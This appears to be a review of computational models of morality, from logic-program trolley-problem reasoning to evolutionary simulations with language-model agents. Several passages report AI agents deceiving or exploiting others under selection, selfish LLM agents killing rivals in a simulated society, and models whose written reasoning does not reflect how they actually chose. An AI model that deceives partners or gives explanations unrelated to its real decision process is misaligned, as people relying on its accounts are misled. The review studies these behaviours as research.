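Saptawijaya and Pereira's *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics* describes a program that chooses between actions in the trolley problem. It first uses abduction, normally a search for hypotheses that would explain an observation, to find actions that would achieve a goal, such as saving the five people on the track. A constraint then removes any action that involves intentional killing, and a preference rule picks the remaining action with the fewest deaths. Five people die if the agent only watches and one dies if it diverts the trolley,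 so the program chooses to divert it, provided this doesn't count as intentional killing.

In these programs, the modeller had to define intentional killing separately for each case. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, use a more general test based on the doctrine of double effect, which forbids harm as a means to a good end but can allow it as a side effect. The program asks whether the five would have survived if the trolley had not hit the man. It answers in three steps, adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

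1. Explain what happened (the agent diverted the trolley) and keep that explanation fixed.
2. Make "the trolley hits the man" false, without changing anything else.
3. Work out whether the five survive.

The five would survive even if the trolley did not hit the man, because it has left their track. Hitting him is a side effect, so the doctrine permits the action. But if the side track loops back towards the five and only the man's body can stop the trolley, they would die without the collision. Hitting him is then a means of saving them, and the doctrine forbids it.

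Saptawijaya and Pereira combine the two cases in a scenario where fog hides the loop in the side track. The agent thinks the track is straight and diverts the trolley, then discovers the loop when the fog lifts. The program can classify the action as permissible given what the agent knew when it acted and impermissible given what it learned later, which is how people often excuse an honest mistake.

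In one study that Pereira and Saptawijaya cite, 56 per cent of people thought it permissible to divert the trolley onto the loop. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to accommodate this view. It permits an agent to act *because* a harm will occur, but not *in order to* bring it about. The program applies the doctrine by checking whether the agent put the man on the track. If the agent pushed him there, both this doctrine and the doctrine of double effect forbid the action.

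The counterfactual test can fail when several agents cause the same harm. In one of Pereira and Saptawijaya's examples, two allied countries bomb civilians to terrorise an enemy into ending a war. Without one country's killings, the other's would still have ended the war, so testing each country separately would class its killings as a side effect. Pereira and Saptawijaya avoid this by treating the bombing as a joint action and removing both countries' killings at once, though someone must still decide which agents are acting jointly.

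They built a prototype, QUALM, whose verdicts agree with those in the literature. This is weak evidence about human psychology, because the modellers already knew the expected verdict when they wrote the rules for each case. They claim only that logic programming can express these doctrines. The same study found that most people couldn't justify their verdicts, even though the verdicts were consistent with double effect. The program may therefore reach the same verdicts as people through different reasoning.

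QUALM can also adopt new moral rules during a task. In a story about a robot sent to save a princess, the robot's utilitarian rule lets it fight only guards it is likely to survive, so it chooses a human ninja over a giant spider. The princess then forbids it to kill humans, and the robot gives up. When she orders it to save her at any risk, it fights the spider and dies. The robot can follow a new rule or report a conflict between rules, but it cannot judge whether the princess has the authority to impose a rule.

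### The missing bridge to populations

Pereira and Saptawijaya want to place agents with this kind of moral reasoning in networked populations, where the agents could use it to refine their strategies. So far, the agents in these populations have only the simple abilities described earlier, and none of them runs the trolley programs. They also cannot copy a useful rule from another agent's strategy into their own.

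Pereira and Saptawijaya ask whether findings about reasoning individuals carry over to evolving populations, and vice versa. They cite mathematical results showing that findings do carry over for certain learning methods in a broad class of situations, but say it is still unknown which cognitive abilities this applies to. For human morality, they answer with a "resounding 'Yes'", because morality requires cognition and concerns groups. That is a good reason to study individuals and populations together, but it doesn't show that a result from one kind of model will hold in the other.

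Double effect is hard to study in population models partly because it makes no difference in the donation game, where no action harms one agent as a means of helping another. A population model would need a game with such actions, and perhaps observers who run the counterfactual test before deciding whether to label an agent bad. The resulting norm could then compete with simpler ones like stern judging.

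### ACTWith, a model of conscience

The philosopher James Moor proposed that a robot is competent in an area of ethics if it can justify its decisions as well as good human decision makers can. A program that gives reasons would do well by this standard. In *A General Theory of Moral Agency Grounding Computational Implementations*, White objects that we also need to know where the reasons come from. He wants a single account of moral agency for both people and machines, so that we can judge them by the same standard.

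White's proposal is ACTWith, short for "as-if coming to terms with". The input is another agent's situation. In the "as-if" operation, the agent takes on that situation as if it were its own. In the "coming to terms with" operation, the agent tries to make sense of it. Each operation can be open or closed, which gives four modes. Suppose a landlord learns that a tenant has lost her job. If both operations are open, he feels something of her distress and reconsiders what to do about the rent. If only the as-if operation is open, he feels sorry for her and evicts her anyway. If both are closed, her situation doesn't affect him. The output is the agent's disposition to act, and White identifies the whole process with conscience.

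ACTWith allows an agent with an open conscience to be moved by a harm before causing it, which the guilt models leave out. But it is an architecture, and there are no population results for it. To run it in a population, a modeller would have to specify what opens or closes each operation and how the agent's understanding of a situation changes its choice. A selection model could then test Christopher Boehm's suggestion that conscience evolved because people who restrained their antisocial impulses avoided punishment by the group.

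### Learning what to value

In *Moral Gridworlds* (2020), the philosopher Julia Haas proposed studying moral cognition through what an agent comes to value. A gridworld is a simple simulated environment in which an agent moves between squares and receives rewards. The agent observes its surroundings, learns from the rewards how valuable different situations and actions are, and chooses accordingly. In Haas's main example, based on the ultimatum game, an agent learns to trade off money against fair dealing.

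In a logic program, a ban on intentional killing removes that option, whereas Haas's proposal treats fairness as one value among others, so an agent might refuse to cheat for £5 but do it for £500. Many people make similar trade-offs. Researchers could compare the agent's trade-offs with people's choices at different stakes. They could also study how the trade-offs develop during learning, which isn't possible with fixed strategies.

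Haas presented the framework as a theoretical proposal, without experimental results. As with the learning agents in the previous section, the researcher decides what the environment rewards. Fair learners would spread under selection only if fairness also raised their payoff.

### Emotion and social identity

BayesAct, developed by the computer scientist Jesse Hoey, the psychologist Tobias Schröder and colleagues, adds emotion and identity. It builds on affect control theory, in which the sociologist David Heise used three numbers to represent a culture's feelings about each identity and action, namely how good, how powerful and how active it seems. Researchers estimate these numbers from surveys. An event can create an impression that conflicts with them, and deflection measures the size of the conflict as the sum of the squared differences.

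Suppose people rate a friend at 3 for goodness, but a friend who has just cheated someone gives an impression of −1. The deflection on this scale is (3 − (−1))² = 16. According to the theory, people try to keep deflection low, so someone who thinks of herself as a friend will tend to act like one. If her partner cheats, she can reduce the deflection by deciding he isn't a friend.

A BayesAct agent observes its partner's actions and emotional signals. It assigns probabilities to the identities that it and its partner might have, updates these during the interaction, and chooses an action that balances low deflection against its other goals. In a 2016 experiment by Joshua Jung, Hoey and colleagues, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against other people or one of three programs, and the program that represented identities played most like a person.

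This gives BayesAct better evidence about people than most of the models here, but low deflection isn't the same as moral behaviour. An agent that sees itself as a gangster can keep deflection low by robbing people, and an unexpected act of kindness would raise it. The theory predicts what people in a given culture will find fitting, including immoral acts.

### Inferring what a partner values

The most direct link between a detailed model of the individual and evolution comes from Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*. Their agent, the *Bayesian Reciprocator*, infers what other agents value from how they behave, and cares about those that seem to share its own values. Its utility is

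own payoff + sum over the others of (their payoff × belief that they have this same utility function)

In a donation game, let p be the agent's belief that its partner is also a Reciprocator. Helping then changes its utility by pb − c, so it helps when

p > c/b

This is again the condition rb > c, but r now represents a belief instead of assortment. Reciprocators meet others at random and can't see their preferences, so they must infer them.

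Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, so a Reciprocator helps if p is above one third. Bob, a Reciprocator, initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Alice is one too, a 25 per cent chance that she is selfish and a 25 per cent chance that she is altruistic, meaning she values everyone's payoff as much as her own. If every agent does the opposite of what it intends 5 per cent of the time, Bayes' rule gives Bob these beliefs after one move by Alice.

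| What Bob did before | What Alice does | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Helps | 66% | 2% | 33% |
| Nothing yet | Refuses | 9% | 86% | 5% |
| Refused to help | Helps | 9% | 5% | 86% |
| Refused to help | Refuses | 66% | 33% | 2% |

Unlike the simple recogniser described earlier, Bob infers what Alice must want and believe for her action to make sense. If she moves first and refuses to help, he counts it heavily against her. If he has just refused to help her, he counts her refusal slightly in her favour, because another Reciprocator would have done the same.

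To do this, Bob needs to know what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by giving each group of agents a single set of beliefs, based on what all its members have seen. This works well when interactions are either private or visible to everyone. If different observers see different events, an agent in a population of N may have to track up to 2ᴺ groups, or 1,024 when N is ten.

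The same reasoning lets the agents recover from mistakes. If Bob's refusal was an accident and Alice is a Reciprocator, she refuses in return. Bob now thinks it 66 per cent likely that she is a Reciprocator, so he helps her. That raises her belief that he is a Reciprocator from 9 to 50 per cent, and she starts helping too.

### Reciprocators under selection

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested Reciprocators in two settings. In the first, a program made every decision new by randomly drawing the number of options, their costs and their benefits, and no option had a label such as "cooperate". Populations of ten agents contained Reciprocators, selfish agents and altruists.

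With an error rate of 2.5 per cent, Reciprocators became the most common type once each pair made at least three decisions together. With nine decisions, they did better than selfish agents at error rates up to about 30 per cent. They also succeeded when no pair met twice, provided enough interactions were visible to everyone. Perception errors were more damaging because agents wrongly assumed they had all seen the same thing. Selfish agents took over once these errors reached 7.5 per cent. Disagreement between observers similarly harmed stern judging.

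The other setting was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 100 agents. The opponents included unconditional cooperators and defectors, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, and strategies designed to extort more than an equal share. Reciprocators were the most common type for nearly all combinations of game length, error rate and benefit that the researchers tried. The other cooperative strategies failed at error rates above 10 per cent, while Reciprocators still led at two to three times that rate. These results also held against every deterministic strategy that depends only on the previous round.

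The opponents were easier to identify than real ones might be. A Reciprocator's initial beliefs cover every type in the contest, so it has a hypothesis about every agent it meets. The selfish agents consider only the present decision and don't cooperate to gain a good reputation. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that an agent can't fake a Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it. But an agent that knew the length of the game could behave like a Reciprocator until its last move and then save c by refusing to help. The payoffs also include no deduction for the considerable calculation involved.

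Reciprocators stop helping agents they take to be altruists. In the third row of the table, Alice helps Bob after he refused to help her, and he concludes that she is probably an altruist. His belief that she is a Reciprocator falls to 9 per cent, so he stops helping her. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the Reciprocator a "parochial cooperator" because it values only those it recognises as its own type. This selectiveness protects a population from the drift towards unconditional cooperation that undermined proposers and tit-for-tat, but many people would consider it wrong to exploit someone for being generous.

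### How much insight into others pays

A better understanding of others may not always spread. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, found that cooperation favoured less sophisticated reasoning about others, and that sophisticated agents couldn't fully exploit simpler ones even in competition. They didn't need to invoke biological costs to explain why people's insight into others is limited.

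*Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara et al., 2024) reports a related result in the centipede game, where two players take turns either to end the game with the larger share of a pot or to let the pot grow. If both reason perfectly, the first player ends the game at once. In a finite population, agents that reasoned only a limited number of steps ahead did well, as long as they sometimes made mistakes and the gain from waiting was large enough.

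The type of game probably accounts for some of the difference. In *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, Qi and Vul argue that the usual games are too simple to require theory of mind, because an agent that always faces the same payoffs can manage with a fixed rule. Even modest inference may be enough in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, for example, Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) study a version of tit-for-tat that learns about its opponent from experience.

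### Detail, evidence and populations

| Model | Psychological detail | Evidence or possible test | Use in populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic programs | Explicit reasons; means and side effects | Verdicts match published ones; new cases would be a better test | None yet; each case needs its own rules |
| ACTWith | Empathy and conscience | Needs a more exact specification | None yet |
| Moral gridworlds | Learned values and trade-offs | Could be compared with people's choices | Feasible with existing learning methods |
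| BayesAct | Emotion, identity and culture | Compared with human play | Possible, but needs a rule for selection |
| Bayesian Reciprocator | Others' values and beliefs | Tested against rival strategies | Already competes under selection |

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues could put their agent under selection because it bases every decision on payoffs alone, and selection acts on payoffs. This also limits the agent's psychology: it has no emotions, can't explain itself and doesn't distinguish harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect. Bayesian theory of mind has matched people's judgements in other tasks, such as telling whether one agent is helping another, but the evolutionary results come only from contests between programs.

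Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that a Reciprocator could punish if it gave negative weight to some agents' payoffs, and that it could learn its initial beliefs or inherit them culturally. The doctrine of double effect would be harder to add, because the agent evaluates only the payoffs an action produces and ignores how the action produces them. Diverting the trolley saves five people and kills one whether the side track is straight or looped, so a Reciprocator that cared equally about all six would treat the two cases alike.

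## Language-model agents in evolving populations

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had to specify in advance everything their Reciprocator could want or believe. A language model can instead read about a situation described in ordinary words and reply with a decision and reasons for it. Researchers have begun to use language models as agents in evolutionary simulations in three ways.

| Design | What the language model does | What spreads or disappears |
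|---|---|---|
| Written strategies | Writes a strategy before the game, which then runs as code | Strategies or general attitudes |
| Models as players | Chooses each move during the game | Whole models, such as GPT or Gemini |
| Simulated lives | Plans, talks and acts as a character with a given moral outlook | Moral outlooks, which offspring inherit |

When language models are the players, researchers usually measure their average payoffs first and then put these into the replicator equation or the imitation rule. The language models themselves don't change as the simulated population evolves.

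### A simulated hunter-gatherer society

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral*, made the fullest attempt so far to put the missing psychology into an evolutionary model. They later revised the paper and published a version as *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (2026). Their agents all want to survive and reproduce, but each has one of four moral outlooks, which a prompt describes:

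- *Universal* agents help anyone and harm nobody, even when others exploit them.
- *Reciprocal* agents help those who show the same concern in return.
- *Kin-focused* agents care only about their relatives.
- *Selfish* agents care about nobody. They have children but don't look after them.

The agents live in a text-based world where their health declines over time, and they die when it runs out. They can gather plants safely or hunt animals, which restore more health but can injure the hunter. Hunting together improves the odds of success. Agents can also give health to others, send messages, rob and fight. Newborns have little health and usually need food from their parents. They inherit their parents' outlook exactly, so no new outlooks appear.

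At each step, the language model reads an agent's situation and recent events, then updates notes on every other agent and every hunted animal. The notes on each agent cover past dealings, a judgement of that agent and a plan for dealing with them. The notes on each animal include whether the participants in the hunt divided the meat fairly. The model then chooses an action and checks that it fits the agent's outlook.

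To test whether the agents stayed in character, Zhou and colleagues used another model to infer each agent's outlook from its behaviour. It was right 89 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 78 per cent without the memory notes and to 67 per cent without any of the added components.

Each of the 20 runs started with two agents of each type. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps.

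| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of talk per step instead of two | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Outlooks hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the baseline, food was plentiful and agents could see each other's outlooks. Kin-focused agents did best there because they accepted help from universal agents and spent the surplus on their children. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents shared with each other and excluded free-riders. When agents had less time to talk, kin-focused agents did badly because they looked for a clear signal from others before joining a hunt.

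Zhou and colleagues argue that judging others takes time and that a mistake can drive away a good partner. Universal agents avoid both problems because they help everyone, and nobody can mistake them for anything else. This would explain why they survived in every run with hidden outlooks.

The counts support this argument only weakly. If universal agents had kept their baseline survival rate of one half, they would have had a 6 per cent chance of surviving all four of those runs. Reciprocal agents survived in half of the runs with hidden outlooks and only a quarter of the baseline runs, although they should suffer most when they can't see whom to trust. They also survived more often than universal agents when there was less time to talk, which should also make it harder to judge whom to trust.

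Selfish agents survived in only four of the 20 runs, fewer than any other type. Other agents had little reason to help them, and the selfish agents' children went unfed. When food was scarce, a few selfish agents also killed each other, reasoning that another selfish agent would never share and was therefore a dangerous competitor. Zhou and colleagues call this self-purging. But selfish agents survived in a quarter of the runs with scarce food, the same proportion as in the baseline, so the killings may not have made much difference.

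Studies with this design generally have few runs, because a language model has to reason for every agent at every step. Alexander and Skyrms, by contrast, could run their cake-division model 100,000 times. Zhou and colleagues repeated the baseline eight times with each of two other models, and kin-focused agents again did best most often. They ran the other three settings, on which the argument about judgement depends, with only one model.

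### Strategies written by language models

A language model that writes strategies has to run only once, so researchers can simulate far more contests. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the three kinds started in equal numbers and made no errors, the aggressive ones took over in at most 19 per cent of runs, compared with 35 to 66 per cent when they started in the majority. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four later models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

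Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude for each of three prompts. The default prompt described the game in game-theoretic terms, another presented it as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and the third asked the model to criticise and improve its default answer. The strategies then played each other for 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Each population had 12 agents. Each agent had one attitude and played a random strategy of that kind in every match. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and each copy replaced another agent. This continued until all 12 had the same attitude. The table shows how often that attitude was aggressive across the 12 combinations of model and prompt, with 500 runs for each combination.

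| Starting population | By chance | No errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

In runs without errors that started with equal shares of each attitude, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations and the neutral attitude in the other two. The low share of aggressive takeovers is more informative than this difference, which means little because neutral strategies cooperated with each other at least 88 per cent of the time under the default prompt.

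The length of the game partly explains this, because the gain from a surprise defection is negligible over 1,000 rounds. Under the default prompt, Claude's aggressive strategies earned about 1.9 per round against its cooperative ones, which mostly stopped cooperating with them. When two cooperative strategies played each other, each earned almost 3 per round.

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model best predicts the outcome, although the two Google models differed considerably. The prompt seems to matter at least as much. With the default prompt and an even starting mix, aggressive strategies took over in 14 per cent of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 per cent for each of the other models. Disguising the game raised the share for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2 to 24 per cent. When aggressive strategies started in the majority, asking Claude to improve its strategies raised the share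 of runs they took over from 12 to 59 per cent.

From an even start without errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave almost the same results as Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the default prompt. But when aggressive agents started in the majority, they took over in 12 per cent of runs with the newer model and 36 per cent with the older one if there were no errors, and in 60 and 41 per cent if there were. Rankings of companies by how cooperative their models are don't seem to last either. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) tested an earlier generation of models in a game of giving based on reputation, and found Claude the most cooperative and OpenAI's model the least. In Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, OpenAI's model was the most cooperative.

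### Larger groups and larger populations

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports much worse outcomes. It covers three models and three group dilemmas: a public goods game, a shared resource that can run out, and a game in which the group must avert a disaster. The simulation assumes that users see how well other people's agents do and copy the successful ones. Larger groups ended up mostly selfish, with low welfare, in all three games. In groups of four, competition between groups preserved some cooperation in the first two games but not in the third.

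According to Zúñiga Bolívar, the same study found that newer models made outcomes worse. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the form of selection explains why the two studies' results conflict.

The games themselves may be a better explanation. In a two-player game, an agent can retaliate against a defector without hurting anyone else. In a public goods game, it can retaliate only by withholding its contribution, which also hurts the contributors. The temptation to free-ride can also grow with group size. If the multiplier stays at 3, a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.75 in a group of four but only 0.075 in a group of 40.

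This could also reconcile the findings about newer models. A newer model may be better at writing whatever kind of strategy a user requests. More effective selfish strategies would do limited damage among partners who retaliate, but much more in a large group that can't single out free-riders.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) measured the separate effect of population size in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, holding group size at six. In their game, each player starts with 40 units and may contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 per player, or 2 per round.

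Five models played 3,950 games, and the imitation rule was applied to the expected payoffs. In a population of six that formed a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its partners. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its share.

Suppose p = 0.9 and five players contribute 20 each, while the sixth skips the last round and contributes 18. The group has 118 units and misses the target. The five can expect to keep 0.1 × 20 = 2 units each and the sixth 0.1 × 22 = 2.2. Skipping the last round reduces the sixth player's expected payoff from 20 to 2.2, but it still does better than the rest of the group. If those are the only agents it competes with, its strategy spreads. In a larger population, it also competes with agents in groups that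 met the target and kept 20.

At p = 0.9, groups met the target 47 per cent of the time when selection in the population of six determined the mix of models, compared with 76 per cent when the researchers chose models at random. Gemini already took the lead in a population of seven or eight. Neither result held under weak selection, and removing one of the competing models could also change the outcome.

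### Contributions that hardly depend on the stakes

Gemini did not succeed by weighing the risk. A group does best on average by contributing nothing if the risk p is below one half, and by meeting the target exactly if p is above one half. Yet four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive risk level. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and a contribution could benefit nobody. Human groups, by contrast, had met the target in half of their games at 90 per cent risk and in none at 10 per cent.

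Huynh and colleagues then reworded the prompt. Removing moral and emotive language, such as "disaster", made little difference. When told that only their own cash mattered, two models cut their contributions at zero risk from about 20 units to nearly nothing, but still contributed about 20 at a risk of 10 per cent. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a low contribution at low risk to an equal share at high risk.

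Three models could usually identify the choice with the higher expected payoff, and changed their answer correctly as the risk changed, but this hardly affected what they contributed. Their ability to explain a choice therefore did not show how they made it. This is a problem for Zhou and colleagues, who use their agents' written reasoning to explain why some outlooks failed.

Language models also respond to the size of payoffs when they shouldn't, because multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number leaves the best choices unchanged. In the imitation rule, however, this scaling has the same effect as raising β, which made cooperation rarer in the earlier donation game. Larger payoffs therefore lead to more defection in an evolving population.

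In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested five language models in 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with payoffs from a hundredth to a thousand times the original. Averaged over the models, larger payoffs led to more cooperation. When payoffs were at least a quarter of the original, 26 to 31 per cent of the models' play looked most like unconditional defection. The share of unconditional defectors in the evolutionary baseline was 45 to 100 per cent.

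Two models, GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20, produced most of this contrast. Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 per cent depending on the payoffs, while Qwen3 became slightly less cooperative as payoffs grew. The baseline also measures something different, namely which strategies spread by imitation, whereas the language models did not imitate anyone and only the payoffs in their prompts changed. If people chose among these models by their results, larger payoffs would still strengthen selection for whichever model did best.

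Each prompt also included the sentence "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest payoff scales, all five models cooperated more when given the "selfish" sentence, and two of them did so at every scale. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, where "cooperative" may have suggested helping the police, but Han and colleagues did not establish the cause. Researchers who assign moral characters by prompt therefore need a check like the one Zhou and colleagues made.

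### Contracts, reputations and readable programs

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several mechanisms for sustaining cooperation. Six models played four social dilemmas under instructions to maximise their own points. Without any mechanism, all except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected. By contrast, players in the disaster game contributed generously, but its standard prompt didn't tell them what to aim for.

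The researchers then added one mechanism at a time:

- *Repetition*: the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round.
- *Reputation*: players change partners and see each partner's recent history, with or without the histories of that partner's earlier partners.
- *Mediation*: players can let a third party choose for them, and its choice may depend on who else has done so.
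- *Contracts*: players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average payoff after the replicator equation shifted the population towards more successful models.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
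| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection slightly reduced already low cooperation when there was no mechanism, but produced almost full cooperation with repetition, mediation or contracts. These contracts resemble the agreements in the models by Pereira's group, except that arranging one doesn't reduce anybody's payoff and the players can rely on the payments. High arrangement costs and weak enforcement undermined agreements in the earlier models, so contracts may work less well outside the simulation.

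Reputation was surprisingly ineffective at promoting cooperation. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history. They received records of past behaviour but no norm for judging it, and work on indirect reciprocity shows that cooperation depends heavily on that norm. Tewolde and colleagues suggest testing versions with explicit norms.

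*CoopEval* shows that selection can favour cooperative behaviour in language models with selfish instructions, if the rules reward cooperation. The models mostly justified their decisions by self-interest, so their cooperation is not evidence of a moral motive.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) adds a preliminary result on punishment. Its agents played a diner's dilemma, in which people who split a restaurant bill are tempted to order expensive dishes, and used the imitation rule to copy one another. There were signs that cooperation could evolve when the prompt specified exactly how much payoff the punisher and the punished would each lose.

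Agents could also show their intentions by making their programs public. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that could read the opponent's code before choosing a move. Public code could make guilt harder to fake, since a program can't easily hide what it will do, but models sometimes misread the code. When asked to tell from a program's code whether it would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner, the best model was right 88 per cent of the time.

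They then gave agents one of three aims: to maximise their payoff by any means, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to use deception where it helped. Under the replicator equation, agents free to use any means took over the population in a game about collecting coins on a grid. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Readable code therefore didn't rule out deception, though deceptive agents gained only moderately from honest ones.

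### Morality learned from human text

The main objection to using these agents to study the origin of morality is that they are already shaped by human morality. A language model is trained on text by people who already had ideas about fairness, loyalty and revenge, and that text probably includes descriptions of tit-for-tat. A simulation that starts with such agents can't explain how creatures without moral ideas acquired them.

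Zhou and colleagues partly accept this. They say that each agent's behaviour results from its prompt, and that only the outcome for the population is a discovery. No prompt specifies which outlook will survive when food is scarce. In the older models, too, researchers choose the strategies and selection determines which ones last.

The reply is good, but it understates how much depends on the training text. The prompt describes a selfish agent only as caring about nobody, not as seeing others of its kind as deadly rivals and attacking first. The language model may have inferred this behavior from the situation or learned it from the many stories in which selfish survivors turn on each other. In an ordinary evolutionary model, the researcher would have had to write "attack other selfish agents" into the strategy, where everyone could see the assumption.

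The agents are designed to record a judgement of each hunt's fairness in their notes, so the simulation assumes that even selfish agents have a concept of fairness from the start. It can therefore show how much different uses of moral judgement benefit an agent, but not how moral judgement began.

Agreement between different language models is weak evidence against the objection, because companies train them on much of the same human writing. Hiding familiar cues is a better test. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner replaced all the names in the programs with meaningless strings, and the models' accuracy fell only slightly, so the models weren't just recognising famous strategies by name. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner still acknowledge that writing about strategy in the training data may have influenced the programs the models produced.

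Zúñiga Bolívar's disguised prompt removed the vocabulary of game theory and presented the game as a trade negotiation. With strategies from all four models, aggressive agents then took over populations without errors more often than under the default prompt, whether or not they started in the majority. Some of the cooperation under the default prompt may therefore have come from recognising a well-known game. But the trade setting may itself have invited tougher play.

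The objection matters much less when the question is about language models themselves. If users copy the agents that do best, whatever those agents learned from human text is part of what spreads. Researchers would then need to know how the agents treat each other when the prompt contains no moral words. Zhou and colleagues' simulation could help answer this if they described each outlook only by how much weight it gives to the survival of others, and compared which outlooks lasted. They have tried two rewordings of their prompts, but measured only whether another model could still recognise the agents' outlooks.
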